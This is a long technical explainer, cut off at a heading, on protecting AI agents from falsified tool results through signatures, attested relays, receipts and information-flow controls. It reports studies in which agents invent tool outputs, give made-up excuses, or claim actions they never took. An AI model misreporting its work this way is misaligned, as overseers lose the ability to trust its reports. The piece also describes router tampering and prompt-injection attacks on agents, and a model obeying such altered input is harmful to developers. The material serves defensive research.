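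If each agent has its own identity, the company can cut off one that misbehaves without stopping the others, and investigators can find everything it did. But a deceived agent still has a valid identity. It would also pass a test that it is running unmodified code, because a false version number in the conversation doesn't change the program.

Credentials determine how much a deceived agent can do. The agencies illustrate this with an invented company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

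OAuth, the standard that MCP uses for authorisation, lets a service issue a token for a limited purpose and time. The agent in the examplelib case might get a token that lets it read one repository and propose a change, but not publish a release. Short lifetimes would also have made the credentials stolen through LiteLLM less useful, although malware that is still running can steal each new token as it arrives.

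Deciding which privileges to grant is harder. A payroll program does much the same thing every month, whereas a coding agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another repository. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. One partial answer is to start the agent with read access and issue further credentials only when a step requires them. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend such just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions.

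The policy engine should also check permissions on every request. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, the system checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up, and the agent keeps using them. An attacker who later compromises the agent's scheduling component can use those permissions to reach account-management functions.

### Mutual TLS

In mutual TLS, the agent's software and the server both present certificates, so the service can reject clients it doesn't recognize. The server's certificate, which most tools already check, protects against impostor servers.

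Mutual TLS can still prevent some false results inside a company. Companies usually issue the certificates themselves and can set their tools to accept no other authority for internal services. The tools would then reject a false certificate for those services from a public CA such as DigiNotar. Mutual TLS also stops clients without a valid certificate from planting false data that an agent will read later. For example, a web page that reached a local MCP server through DNS rebinding would normally have no agent certificate to present.

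Public services such as PyPI don't ask for client certificates, so mutual TLS works mainly with a company's own services and those of its partners. If an agent uses a model router, mutual TLS ends at the router, just as ordinary TLS does.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend mutual TLS for all calls between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that neither side could later deny what it sent. This overstates what TLS does. The certificates establish who took part in the connection, but both sides hold the keys that protect the messages, so either could have produced a given record. If the advisory service denied sending "2.2.0", the company's copy of the reply would not prove otherwise unless the service had signed it.

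### Approvals, outbound limits and isolation

The policy engine can approve routine actions automatically and leave serious ones to a person. The agencies include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records among the serious ones. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval.

Asking a person to approve every call is impractical. At 15 seconds a call, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would take up 50 minutes of somebody's time, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. Approval also helps only if the person has information the agent lacks. If a request to install 2.2.0 comes with the advisory reply as evidence, the reviewer sees the same false value the agent saw. The reviewer would do better to check the project's own release notes.

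**Restricted outbound connections** are probably the best of these controls at preventing false results. If a company's network allows model traffic only to one provider's address, a planted file that redirects Claude Code to an attacker's server will cut the agent off from its model but won't let the attacker alter its results. The restriction also makes it harder to send stolen credentials out.

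A company should enforce this limit at a gateway outside the agent's machine. A malicious package runs with the agent's permissions and may be able to ignore or change a setting in the agent's own software. Even then, the limit has gaps:

- An approved server can deliver something harmful. The malicious LiteLLM versions came from PyPI, which most Python projects need.
- Thieves can send data through a service that the company allows for other reasons.
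- The company's gateway never sees the connections of tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as Anthropic's web search.

The agencies' suggestion that a person review outgoing connections would be unworkable for an agent that does research on the web. It makes more sense for the gateway to allow known destinations and for a person to approve new ones.

**Isolation** means running the agent in a container or virtual machine with only the files and credentials it needs, so a malicious package installed there can damage or steal less. Rose and colleagues describe a version in which each approved application runs in its own sandbox and the enforcement point refuses requests from other programs on the machine. They warn that the organisation has to maintain these sandboxes and may not see everything that happens on the machine.

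If each tool has its own sandbox, a compromised library in the advisory tool can falsify only that tool's results, not the rest of the conversation. But the agent's work eventually leaves the sandbox. The harm reaches the real project if the agent proposes pinning examplelib to 2.2.0 and a developer accepts the change.

### Logs

The joint guidance recommends logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and giving agents no write access to the logs. The DigiNotar case shows why that separation matters, since the intruder tampered with logs stored on the compromised servers.

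With such logs, a company that learned about the false advisory could find every agent that had received "2.2.0" and every project that had acted on it, but not where the value had changed. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agent logs are long and repetitive, and that tools may do much of their work outside the system the company monitors. For example, the logs would not include a remote MCP server's own lookups.

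### Protecting the requester from the answer

The main objection to applying zero trust to agents is that it protects resources by controlling which requesters can reach them, whereas an agent is a requester that needs protection from what the resources return.

SP 800-207 largely supports this. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of access decisions, and most of the policy engine's inputs concern the requester, its device and the rules for access. In their model, the resource sits beyond the enforcement point, in the equivalent of the airport's trusted area. They also note that the enforcement point cannot apply policies beyond its position in the traffic flow. In the examplelib case, somebody has tampered with the advisory service, which lies beyond the company's gateway.

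A defender of zero trust could reply that the fifth tenet also requires the organisation to monitor the integrity of its assets, and that Rose and colleagues say no asset is inherently trusted. The first tenet counts every data source as a resource, so an organisation that follows both tenets should check the advisory service as well as the agent. How much it can check depends on who runs the service.

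A company can verify the software installed on its own tool servers, apply patches and cut off access when something changes unexpectedly. The tenets also cover work with partner organisations. A contract with a partner may provide for audits or prompt reports of break-ins, but these are much weaker safeguards than direct inspection. Mittwald's customers, for example, had a business relationship with their web host but were in no position to find the flaw in its MCP server.

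The fifth tenet hardly applies to public services. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation can't impose its internal policies on outsiders. Their examples are customers and internet users, but the same limit applies to PyPI or a router bought from a reseller. A company can check such a service's certificate and monitor its behaviour, but it can't inspect the machine.

The policy engine can, however, draw on threat intelligence, meaning other people's reports of new attacks, malware and software flaws, and block access accordingly. This protects the requester, because a company could stop its agents from installing a compromised package soon after the first report. It doesn't help anyone who installed the package before that, and PyPI received no report about the malicious LiteLLM versions for more than an hour.

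Even complete access to a server would not show whether its answers are true. The public research services that ignored a misnamed filter were not under attack, so an integrity scan would probably have found nothing wrong with them.

A more promising response is to reverse the roles and treat each tool result as a request to enter the model's context, the text that the model reads. The agent's software then becomes the enforcement point and can hold back a result that fails a check. This goes beyond SP 800-207, although ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend controls wherever information enters the system. Dip and colleagues' software worked roughly like this when it withheld counts that did not add up. A single version number has no such built-in check, so the company would need a second source or a signature from somebody it trusts.

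The objection therefore holds for most of the services agents use. Zero trust can keep an agent from using a public service known to be bad, but it gives the agent little reason to believe what other public services return.

### Official guidance as of December 2026

The US government has published a lot about agent security in 2026, but much of it is still preparatory. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared in January, and the concept paper by Booth and colleagues followed in February.

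The concept paper proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, and includes questions for readers about how zero trust should work for agents. One of its five areas of interest, tracking where prompts and data came from, bears directly on false results. With that tracking, a policy could take their origin into account before an agent acts. The project would start with agents inside organisations, where control is easier, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

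The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists a draft project description among the next steps. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use instead of "AI". NIST has also started a blog series on agent identity, with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

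Guidance on credentials is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines advise government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, including those for API access.

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI through overlays, each of which selects and adjusts the controls for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. The only outline available so far is for predictive AI, so organisations can't yet use an overlay to choose controls for an agent.

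The six agencies' joint guidance, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is the most usable of these documents. It is also the most cautious, since it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A coding agent that can install packages on a developer's machine would often fall outside that limit.

The agencies' advice on tool results is less convincing. They recommend validating tool responses to prevent "malicious or unsafe instructions", which defends against prompt injection but would not catch "2.2.0". They also want agents to consider how trustworthy a data source is, but the models that Yang and colleagues tested still adopted most false search results labelled "Low" for reliability. The agencies' advice to confirm critical facts against multiple sources is more relevant.

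NIST, NSA and CISA's later *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers agents that take significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker directed. It may therefore not apply to an agent that an attacker has misled.

*Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, from the research organisation RAND, makes mostly familiar recommendations, including mutual TLS, access tokens, a single gateway for API traffic and zero trust. It relies largely on software vendors and consultancies for these and names many of their products. Despite its title, it doesn't explain how a tool should sign a result or how an agent should check the signature.

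### Measured effects

Neither the joint guidance nor RAND reports any test of how much these controls reduce the harm from false results. The agencies acknowledge that methods for evaluating agent security are immature and may miss critical problems.

The closest measurements come from tests of command filters against malicious routers. Lists of approved domains and packages blocked all of the malicious calls in some cases and less than a third in others. Those tests involved altered commands, so they didn't measure how often the same lists would stop an honest agent from acting on a false fact. Many such actions would use only approved domains and packages.

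A direct test would give the same agents the same false results with and without each control, then count the harmful actions and the legitimate tasks that the control disrupted. An expired token doesn't work and a blocked connection carries no data, so the basic effect of these controls is fairly predictable. Approval rules need testing more because their value is much harder to predict. It depends on whether somebody anticipated the harmful action and whether the person approving it can recognise the mistake.

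## Signed results and attested relays

Approval rules depend on a reviewer's judgement, but checking a signature can reveal some alterations without it. If the original source signs a message, the recipient can detect later changes, no matter how many relays have handled it. Alternatively, a relay can run in protected hardware that prevents its operator from reading or changing the traffic.

Researchers have built working versions of both signed results and attested relays. But no major model provider yet offers a signature developers can use to check a tool call. Neither approach helps when the source is wrong.

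### Encryption between neighbours

A router decrypts each message from one TLS connection and re-encrypts it for the next. If it changes "2.3.1" to "2.2.0" before re-encrypting, the second connection protects the altered message just as it would have protected the original.

A signature stays attached to the message. The source computes it from the content with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. The router can still read the message, but if it changes anything the signature covers, the check fails, and the router can't make a new signature without the private key. Package registries use the same principle for files. In email, a system called DKIM has the sender's domain sign each message, so the recipient can check it after several mail servers have passed it on.

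### A signed tool call, step by step

Luo and colleagues designed sign-c, a scheme of this kind for model traffic. It places a gateway in front of the model, on the provider's side, and a small program called a shim beside the agent. Suppose the model asks to install examplelib 2.3.1.

The gateway first reduces the response to the parts that determine what the agent will do. These are the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the reason the model stopped writing. Honest routers often reorder fields, change spacing or reassemble a response that arrived in pieces, so a signature over the exact bytes would lead the shim to reject honest traffic. The gateway then signs

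b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

Here s is the session, t is the turn within it, q is the request and c is the part of the response that the agent executes. The function κ converts a message to its reduced form, and H computes a hash.

If the signature covered only the tool call, a router could save a genuine signed call and deliver it again later. For example, it could reuse a call to install examplelib 2.2.0 that the model made for a good reason last year in another project. Including the request in the signature ties the call to the question that produced it. A developer may ask the same question twice and need a different answer the second time, so the signature also includes the session and turn to tell the two occasions apart. Liu and colleagues propose a signed response that instead uses a nonce, a number that the client chooses for one request and never uses again.

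When the response arrives, the shim recomputes both hashes from the request it sent and the tool call it received. It passes the call to the agent only if the hashes, session and turn all match and the signature is valid. Otherwise it discards the call before anything runs and reports whether somebody rewrote the call, changed the request or replayed an old turn. The developer can then try another route.

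A router could also delete the signature and make it look as if the provider never signs. The shim therefore needs the provider's public key in advance, along with a record that this provider signs. It can fetch both directly from the provider's own domain over TLS, but on a network where all traffic goes through the router, they have to be included when the developer installs the shim. The shim can then treat a missing signature as a failure, which leaves the router able only to forward the genuine call or visibly refuse service.

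Luo and colleagues tested sign-c on new-api, a popular open-source router. Sign-c rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time, or about 5 milliseconds for a 30-second reply. In a separate comparison of defences with Claude Opus 4.6, altered responses achieved the attacker's goal in 74.6% of cases with no defence and in none with sign-c. With four defences built mainly against prompt injection, the rate was between 45.6% and 52.9%. This is unsurprising because those defences look for suspicious content, and an altered call can look ordinary.

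Agents sometimes failed to complete a task even when an attack was blocked. In one set of tasks based on the messaging program Slack, they completed 95.2% without an attack and 76.2% under attack with sign-c, presumably because a rejected response leaves a gap in the work.

Binding a response to its request can also expose a falsified tool result, because the advisory reply travels to the model inside a request. If the router changes the reply, the provider signs a hash of the altered request, which doesn't match the hash of what the developer's software sent. In sign-c the shim signs requests too, so the gateway can reject an altered one before the model reads it. But this only works if the hash covers the tool results. Luo and colleagues define the reduced form in terms of tool calls and the reason for stopping, so a developer worried about false results would need a version that also covers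 tool results.

### Relays that are allowed to make changes

Some relays change messages for good reasons. A company's gateway may remove customers' names from requests or add a safety instruction, and a strict signature check would flag both as tampering. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to record such changes.

AEX adds a signed field to the provider's ordinary response, containing hashes of the request and the output. The client can choose whether the request hash covers the whole request or only certain fields. If it names the fields, the hash also records which of them were absent, so a relay can't add one undetected. The client can also supply a nonce and mark the signature as required. A service that can't sign should then return an error rather than an unsigned answer.

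Models often send a response in many small pieces, so AEX links their hashes into a chain:

chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i−1) ‖ H_i)

H_i is a hash of piece i and its number, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The starting value depends on the request. If a relay drops, inserts or reorders a piece, every later value changes, and the final value no longer matches the one the provider signed. If a relay cuts a response short, the response has no valid signature at its end.

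When a trusted gateway changes a request, it signs a statement that it made the change, with hashes of the message before and after. It can do the same for a complete response. The client can then follow the chain from its own request to the one the model received and see who made each change. Wu and colleagues could not determine whether relays that reported thousands of extra input tokens had added text to the request. A signed hash of what reached the provider would let the customer check.

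The chain identifies whoever changed the message, but it does not show that the change was reasonable. If the company's gateway replaced 2.3.1 with 2.2.0 and signed a statement about the change, the chain would still be valid. The client may not be able to see the intermediate version. AEX is also less mature than sign-c. Guan tested a prototype with simulated providers and gateways, not on a router that people use.

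### Signatures on ordinary web data

A model provider's signature covers what the model received and wrote. To detect an earlier change, such as one made by a remote tool server, the developer needs evidence from the advisory service itself.

HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets any web service provide this. The service chooses which parts of a response to sign, such as the status code, certain headers and a hash of the body. The signature can also cover parts of the request, a nonce and an expiry time. Guan notes that the signature remains valid only if any changes are to unsigned parts. Luo and colleagues consider the standard unsuitable for model routers, which routinely rewrite the body, and point out that a relay can remove the signature without anyone noticing.

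Both problems are smaller for an advisory service. The tool server does not need to reformat the reply, so it can pass on the original with its signature, and the developer's software can require a signature. But the tool server must then return the whole signed message, and many servers return only an extract or a summary. The agent's software could check the original and then give the model a shorter version.

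Most web services don't sign their responses. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, can produce evidence of what a server sent without the server's help. A client could forge an ordinary record of a TLS session, because it holds the session keys. In TLSNotary, the client and a second party, the notary, each hold part of the keys and run the client's side of the connection jointly. The web server handles this as a normal connection. Because the client never has the complete keys while the data arrives, it can't forge the server's reply. Afterwards, the client can reveal parts of the reply, such as a version number, and keep the rest private, including any password it used to log in.

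Such a proof is useful when someone else made the connection. A tool running on the developer's own machine doesn't need one, because it has already checked the server's certificate. A remote tool server could use the proof to show that the advisory service returned "2.3.1". A tool server that also controlled the notary could invent the reply, so the developer should run the notary or choose an independent one. Running the connection jointly takes much more computation and network traffic than ordinary TLS, so it suits an occasional important fact better than every search an agent makes. Similar systems replace the joint computation with protected hardware or with a proxy that observes the encrypted traffic.

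### AEGIS

Signing model traffic requires the provider's help, which the provider may never give. AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, is designed to protect agents without that help. It runs the part of the router that handles messages inside a hardware enclave, a protected region of a machine that even its operating system can't read or change.

Isolation alone is no comfort if the isolated program is malicious, so the client also has to know which program is running. The platform computes a hash of the code loaded into the enclave, called a measurement, and signs an attestation that contains it. A connection then works as follows:

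1. A small program on the developer's machine asks for an attestation. The reply includes the measurement, a fresh number and the key that the enclave uses for TLS.
2. The program checks that the signature leads back to the platform's vendor, that the measurement belongs to the code the developer expects, and that the connection uses the key in the attestation.
3. If all of this is right, it sends the request. Otherwise it sends nothing.
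4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to the provider over ordinary TLS and returns the reply unchanged.

Attesting the TLS key prevents the operator from presenting a real enclave's attestation while decrypting the traffic on an ordinary machine. Checking the attestation before sending a request protects any secrets in it. Earlier attested gateways let the client verify the enclave only after sending its request, when it could still reject a false reply but had already sent any password the request contained.

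The operator continues to manage customers, accounts and billing outside the enclave. It supplies the credential for the provider account but can't choose where the message goes, because the measured code fixes the permitted destinations. It can still see message lengths and timing and the number of tokens, and it can refuse service.

The code that handles messages is only 851 lines long, short enough for a developer or their coding agent to read. They can then build it and confirm that the measurement matches. When Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the design's rules, one ordinary coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The results are encouraging, but the test was small, and someone who wanted to hide a flaw would probably disguise it better.

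AEGIS added about six milliseconds per request. The researchers tried four attacks: changing a tool call, swapping a package, tampering only when a trigger appears, and copying secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router and none worked on AEGIS. Signing would have stopped only the first three, because it leaves the traffic readable (although sign-c can optionally encrypt the message body). Stopping the fourth is a real advantage, since more of the routers tested in April used a planted credential than altered a tool call.

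The protection depends on three assumptions:

- **The provider and model are honest.** AEGIS carries a harmful tool call as faithfully as a good one.
- **The hardware is sound.** Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or memory use. These are a concern because the attacker here is the router's operator, who may own the machine. Running the enclave on a cloud platform, as the researchers did, makes physical access harder.
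- **No certificate authority has issued a false certificate for the provider.** Otherwise the enclave could connect to an impostor, as browsers did after the DigiNotar break-in.

An operator who wants to tamper with traffic has no reason to install AEGIS, so AEGIS protects developers only if their software refuses routers that can't present the expected measurement. Xie and colleagues suggest that organisations could require this of any router they use.

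| Design | Who has to adopt it | What a successful check establishes | What a hostile intermediary can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign-c | The model provider | This tool call answers this request and left the provider's gateway unchanged | Refuse service, read the traffic unless the developer also encrypts it |
| AEX | The provider, and gateways that make changes | The request and response belong together, and trusted parties signed any changes | Refuse service, read the traffic |
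| HTTP Message Signatures | The web service | The signed parts are unchanged | Read the data, remove the signature if the client doesn't insist on one |
| TLSNotary | The tool server and a notary | A server with a valid certificate for that name sent the data | Decline to give proof, choose which data to reveal |
| AEGIS | The router's operator | Known code carried the messages | Refuse service, see sizes and timing |

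An advisory service that returned the wrong version would pass all of these checks. If an attacker has changed its database, the service signs "2.2.0" with its real key and every relay passes the reply on unchanged. A valid signature shows where a message came from and that nobody changed it afterwards, unless someone has stolen the private key and can sign anything with it. It does not show that the source was honest, uncompromised or right.

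### Receipts for tool calls

The agent can also misreport a result, telling the developer that a tool worked when it failed or never ran. A receipt is a signed record that a tool ran and what it returned. Software outside the model has to write the receipt, because otherwise an agent that invented a result could invent the receipt too.

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a proxy that sits between an agent's software and its local MCP servers. For each call, the proxy records the tool's name, the arguments, a hash of the output and the time. It also distinguishes four outcomes: the tool succeeded, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed partway through. The proxy signs the record with a key that neither the agent nor the tool server is given, and adds it to a log that exposes later changes. In testing, the log rejected all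 200 altered records.

After the agent writes its reply, a small classifier looks for claims that the agent has done something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and checks for a matching receipt of a successful call. This check is much less reliable than the signatures because ordinary language is hard to match to a list of tool calls. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of the 26 replies with unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 honest ones.

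The proxy also records only the calls that pass through it. Maxwell acknowledges that an agent with direct shell access can act without leaving a receipt, and most coding agents have such access. Their developers would have to record shell commands in the same way.

### Invented values after a tool fails

Agents invent results often enough to make receipts worthwhile. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash by asking it for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call the tool, which always returned something unusable.

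With a typical system prompt, 14.10% of the answers were dishonest. The model either stated a value the tool had not provided or declined with a made-up excuse, such as a policy against discussing balances. None of the answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success with the value blanked out. The model is old, but three others showed the same problem. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined tells the model what to do when a tool fails.

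These cases show why a receipt has to cover the tool's output as well as whether the call succeeded. A tool that reports success but returns a blanked-out value would still get a receipt for a successful call. Even when the receipt covers the output, software has to compare the agent's answer with it to catch an invented value, such as a balance of $4,182.30 that appears in no tool output. But Sethi and colleagues also count answers that repeat a corrupted value from the tool, such as "#Zx!!", and the comparison would miss these because they match the receipt.

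*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested this kind of comparison. Its monitor checks whether the main values in an answer appear in any tool output and, if the task involves a sum or average, recalculates it from the retrieved data. A stronger model also checks for problems during the work. Together, they reduced invented or unsupported answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of faulty runs and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. In an early version, a language model alone judged whether an answer was invented, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

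The remaining errors often began with a plausible tool result. Agents gave wrong answers in 38.3% of runs where a tool returned incomplete data with no error. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent added the rows correctly, and a receipt would have confirmed that the tool returned exactly those rows. A falsified result would pass the same check. Maxwell explicitly excludes tool servers that falsely report success.

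Sethi and colleagues found a simpler remedy for tool failures: a one-sentence instruction telling the model to state whether retrieval succeeded or failed before it answers. This cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%. It works because the model can detect that the value is missing or damaged, but an agent that receives "2.2.0" from the advisory tool would have no sign of a problem and would report that retrieval had succeeded.

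Receipts can also be more precise than a record of each call. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) links each claim in an answer to the exact passage that supports it, the version of the document and the steps the agent took to get there. These links help detect when a genuine citation has been attached to a different claim or run, and the system caught 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. But a simple word-matching test of whether the passage supported the claim accepted all 16 claims written to fool it, so Hu and colleagues treat whether a citation belongs to a claim and whether it supports that claim as separate questions. They also trust the software that records what the agent received, and if that software receives a false reply, the receipt will accurately record the false reply.

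An accurate receipt of a false result can still help an investigator find where the value changed, which ordinary logs don't show. Suppose the advisory service signs its reply, the developer's machine keeps a receipt of what arrived there, and the provider signs a hash of what reached the model. If the signed reply and the receipt both contain "2.3.1" but the provider's hash doesn't match, the change happened between the developer's machine and the model, most likely at the router.

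### What providers sign today

That comparison isn't possible yet. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found no deployed way to sign tool-call arguments, either at the major providers or in the MCP specification (*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*). But *Beyond Training*, a survey Ansari published in September 2026, rates tool-call signing as available now and says Anthropic and Google offer it.

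The disagreement is mostly about who can check the signature. Anthropic and Google both attach signed or encrypted data to their models' responses. The developer's software sends this data back with the next request, and the provider checks its own data. According to Ansari, this lets the provider authenticate continuity but doesn't give anyone else a proof of origin they can verify. Even so, a second rater placed the feature one step further from readiness.

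Anthropic signs the model's reasoning, which it returns as an encrypted "thinking block". AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that the signature lets the API verify that Claude generated the block when somebody sends it back. McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the developer can't check this because Anthropic keeps the key.

Anthropic recently made its own check stricter. According to its *Preserved thinking*, the API now also verifies that a thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. The stricter check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For several other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. It is meant to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models, not to protect developers from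 routers.

Google ties its signatures more closely to tool calls. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models attach a signature to each tool call, or only to the first when they make several at once, and the API rejects requests that lack a required signature. Google also documents a way to skip the check for calls that its model did not generate, such as those in a conversation moved from another model.

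Neither feature would protect the examplelib project from a malicious router. If the router changes the package name in a tool call, the developer's software has no key for detecting the change, so it runs the altered call. The provider may not notice afterwards either, because the router handles traffic in both directions and can show each side a consistent version of the conversation. Liu and colleagues are therefore right about the protection developers need, and Ansari is right that two providers already have some of the technology for it.

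The remaining technical step looks fairly small. Luo and colleagues suggest that a provider could put the signature in a single response header and publish its public key on its own domain. Existing software would ignore the header until someone chose to check it. Providers may have little commercial reason to sign responses, because many people use relays to avoid official prices or regional restrictions. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues reported that the relay services they tested still didn't support such signatures.

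## Cross-checking results and limiting what unverified data can do

Even if every provider and web service signed its messages, a signed message could still contain an error, for example if an advisory service wrongly named 2.2.0 as the fixed release. The agent's software can compare the reply with other sources or limit what the agent may do with unconfirmed values. Comparison works well only when the sources fail independently. Limits on unverified data block most attacks in published tests, but they also block a lot of useful work, and they mostly depend on where the data came from.

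### The oracle problem

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can move money automatically. Many computers run the same contract and must all get the same answer, so the contract can't look up a price or an election result on the web, where two lookups may return different things. Instead, a service called an oracle supplies the fact, and the contract acts on whatever the oracle reports. Blockchain developers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of getting reliable facts this way.

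Blockchain oracles, which supply outside data to programs that act on it, are the closest well-studied precedent for agents that act on tool results. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that blockchain finance services lost over $400 million to 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022, or about $10 million each. An attacker can push up a token's price by buying heavily on a small exchange, without forging any message, and an oracle that copies the price will report it accurately.

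The usual remedy is to ask several reporters. Tellor, for example, takes the median of the values from the first five reporters, according to *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (2021). If three honest reporters give prices of $100, $101 and $102 and two dishonest ones give $5,000, the median is $102. If one of the three honest reporters had also given $5,000, the median would be $5,000. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) notes that reporters in such designs can still collude, and that one party can pose as many. Honest reporters can also all be wrong if they read the same website, so *DORA* (2023) calls for several data sources as well as several reporters.

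Other designs give more weight to reporters with a good record. *Addressing Trust Challenges in Blockchain Oracles Using Asymmetric Byzantine Quorums* (2024) points out that one such system is vulnerable if its most reputable device sends bad data. In another system, an attacker can copy a device and send false data under its identity.

Reporters may also have to put down a deposit and lose some of it if they misbehave, as *Towards Trustworthy DeFi Oracles* (2022) describes for Tellor and Band Protocol. A deposit only deters people who would lose more than they gained by lying, and somebody has to establish the truth before taking the money.

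One way to cross-check a result is to let people dispute it. In a design from *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019), a question comes with a proposed answer and a stake of *d* tokens. Anyone who disagrees can stake 2*d* tokens on a different answer. If nobody does, the proposed answer stands. Otherwise, reporters decide in a final round by committing their tokens to the answers they support. This works if enough reporters know the truth and care about the outcome.

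Agents can borrow the idea of asking several sources, but deposits and disputes are poorly suited to them. PyPI and advisory services don't put down deposits, and an agent usually needs its answer in seconds, which leaves little time for a dispute.

### Majority votes and shared failures

Suppose the agent's software asks three advisory services for the fixed version and takes any answer that at least two of them give. Each service is wrong 1% of the time, and they fail independently. Assume also that a wrong service always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, because services that are wrong in different ways can't outvote a correct one. The majority is wrong when two or three services fail together:

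3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is 0.03%, over 30 times better than a single service.

Now suppose that a tenth of each service's failures come from one shared cause that makes all three wrong at once. This happens 0.1% of the time. Otherwise, each service fails by itself about 0.9% of the time, and the majority is wrong with probability

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

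or 0.12%. The shared cause accounts for most of that, so adding more services hardly helps:

| Number of services | Majority wrong, all failures independent | Majority wrong, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

An agent's sources can share quite a lot:

- **A resolver.** One compromised resolver can misdirect all three lookups, although certificate checks should catch this.
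- **A cloud host.** An intruder at the host may be able to reach all the services that run there.
- **An upstream dataset.** Three advisory services that copy the same vulnerability database will repeat the same typing error.
- **A router.** All three replies pass through it on their way to the model, and it can change every one of them.

The software should compare the replies on the developer's machine before sending anything to the model, because the router could alter replies that pass through it. The router could still alter the comparison result or the tool call that follows, so the software also has to check that the call uses the version the services agreed on.

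These percentages apply only to accidental errors. An attacker can target whatever the services share, and then three services are no better than one. Certificate authorities face the same limit when they check a domain from several locations, since an attacker near the real server can fool all of the checks. If the services share nothing, the attacker has to falsify two of them instead of one, which is harder, but nobody can convert that difficulty into an error rate.

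Honest services can also disagree. On the morning that examplelib 2.3.1 comes out, one service may list it while two still report that no fix exists, and the majority will be out of date. The software could require all three to agree, but if each service has a 1% error rate, it would then reject about 3% of answers even without such delays. The software should decide how to handle disagreements rather than leave that to the model, since models handle conflicting evidence poorly and prompting them to verify it helps only a little.

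### Integrity labels

Often there is no second source. A developer can then use information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and restricts what it may influence. The computer scientist Kenneth Biba set out the basic rule for integrity in 1977. *SPA* (2026) summarises it as follows: low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. When a program combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted.

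Biba's rule is awkward to apply to language models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a model processes its context as one stream, which may mix several sources. It is hard to tell which source shaped a particular output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. An agent that followed the rule strictly could therefore permanently lose permission to send email after reading one web page.

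FIDES, a system from Microsoft, avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the model that makes decisions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the method, which would work roughly like this in the examplelib case:

1. The developer's request counts as trusted. The advisory service's reply gets the label "untrusted".
2. The software stores the reply in a variable, and the planning model sees only the variable's name.
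3. A separate model with no access to tools reads the reply and extracts the version number. The number goes into another untrusted variable.
4. The planning model asks to install whatever version that variable contains. The software fills in the value and checks the labels against a policy before it runs anything.

The policy may require only that the decision to install came from trusted data, or it may also require this of the version number.

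CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in the same year, fixes more of the work in advance. A privileged model writes the whole plan as a Python program from the user's request, before it sees any tool result, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy uses these records to allow or deny each tool call.

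### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

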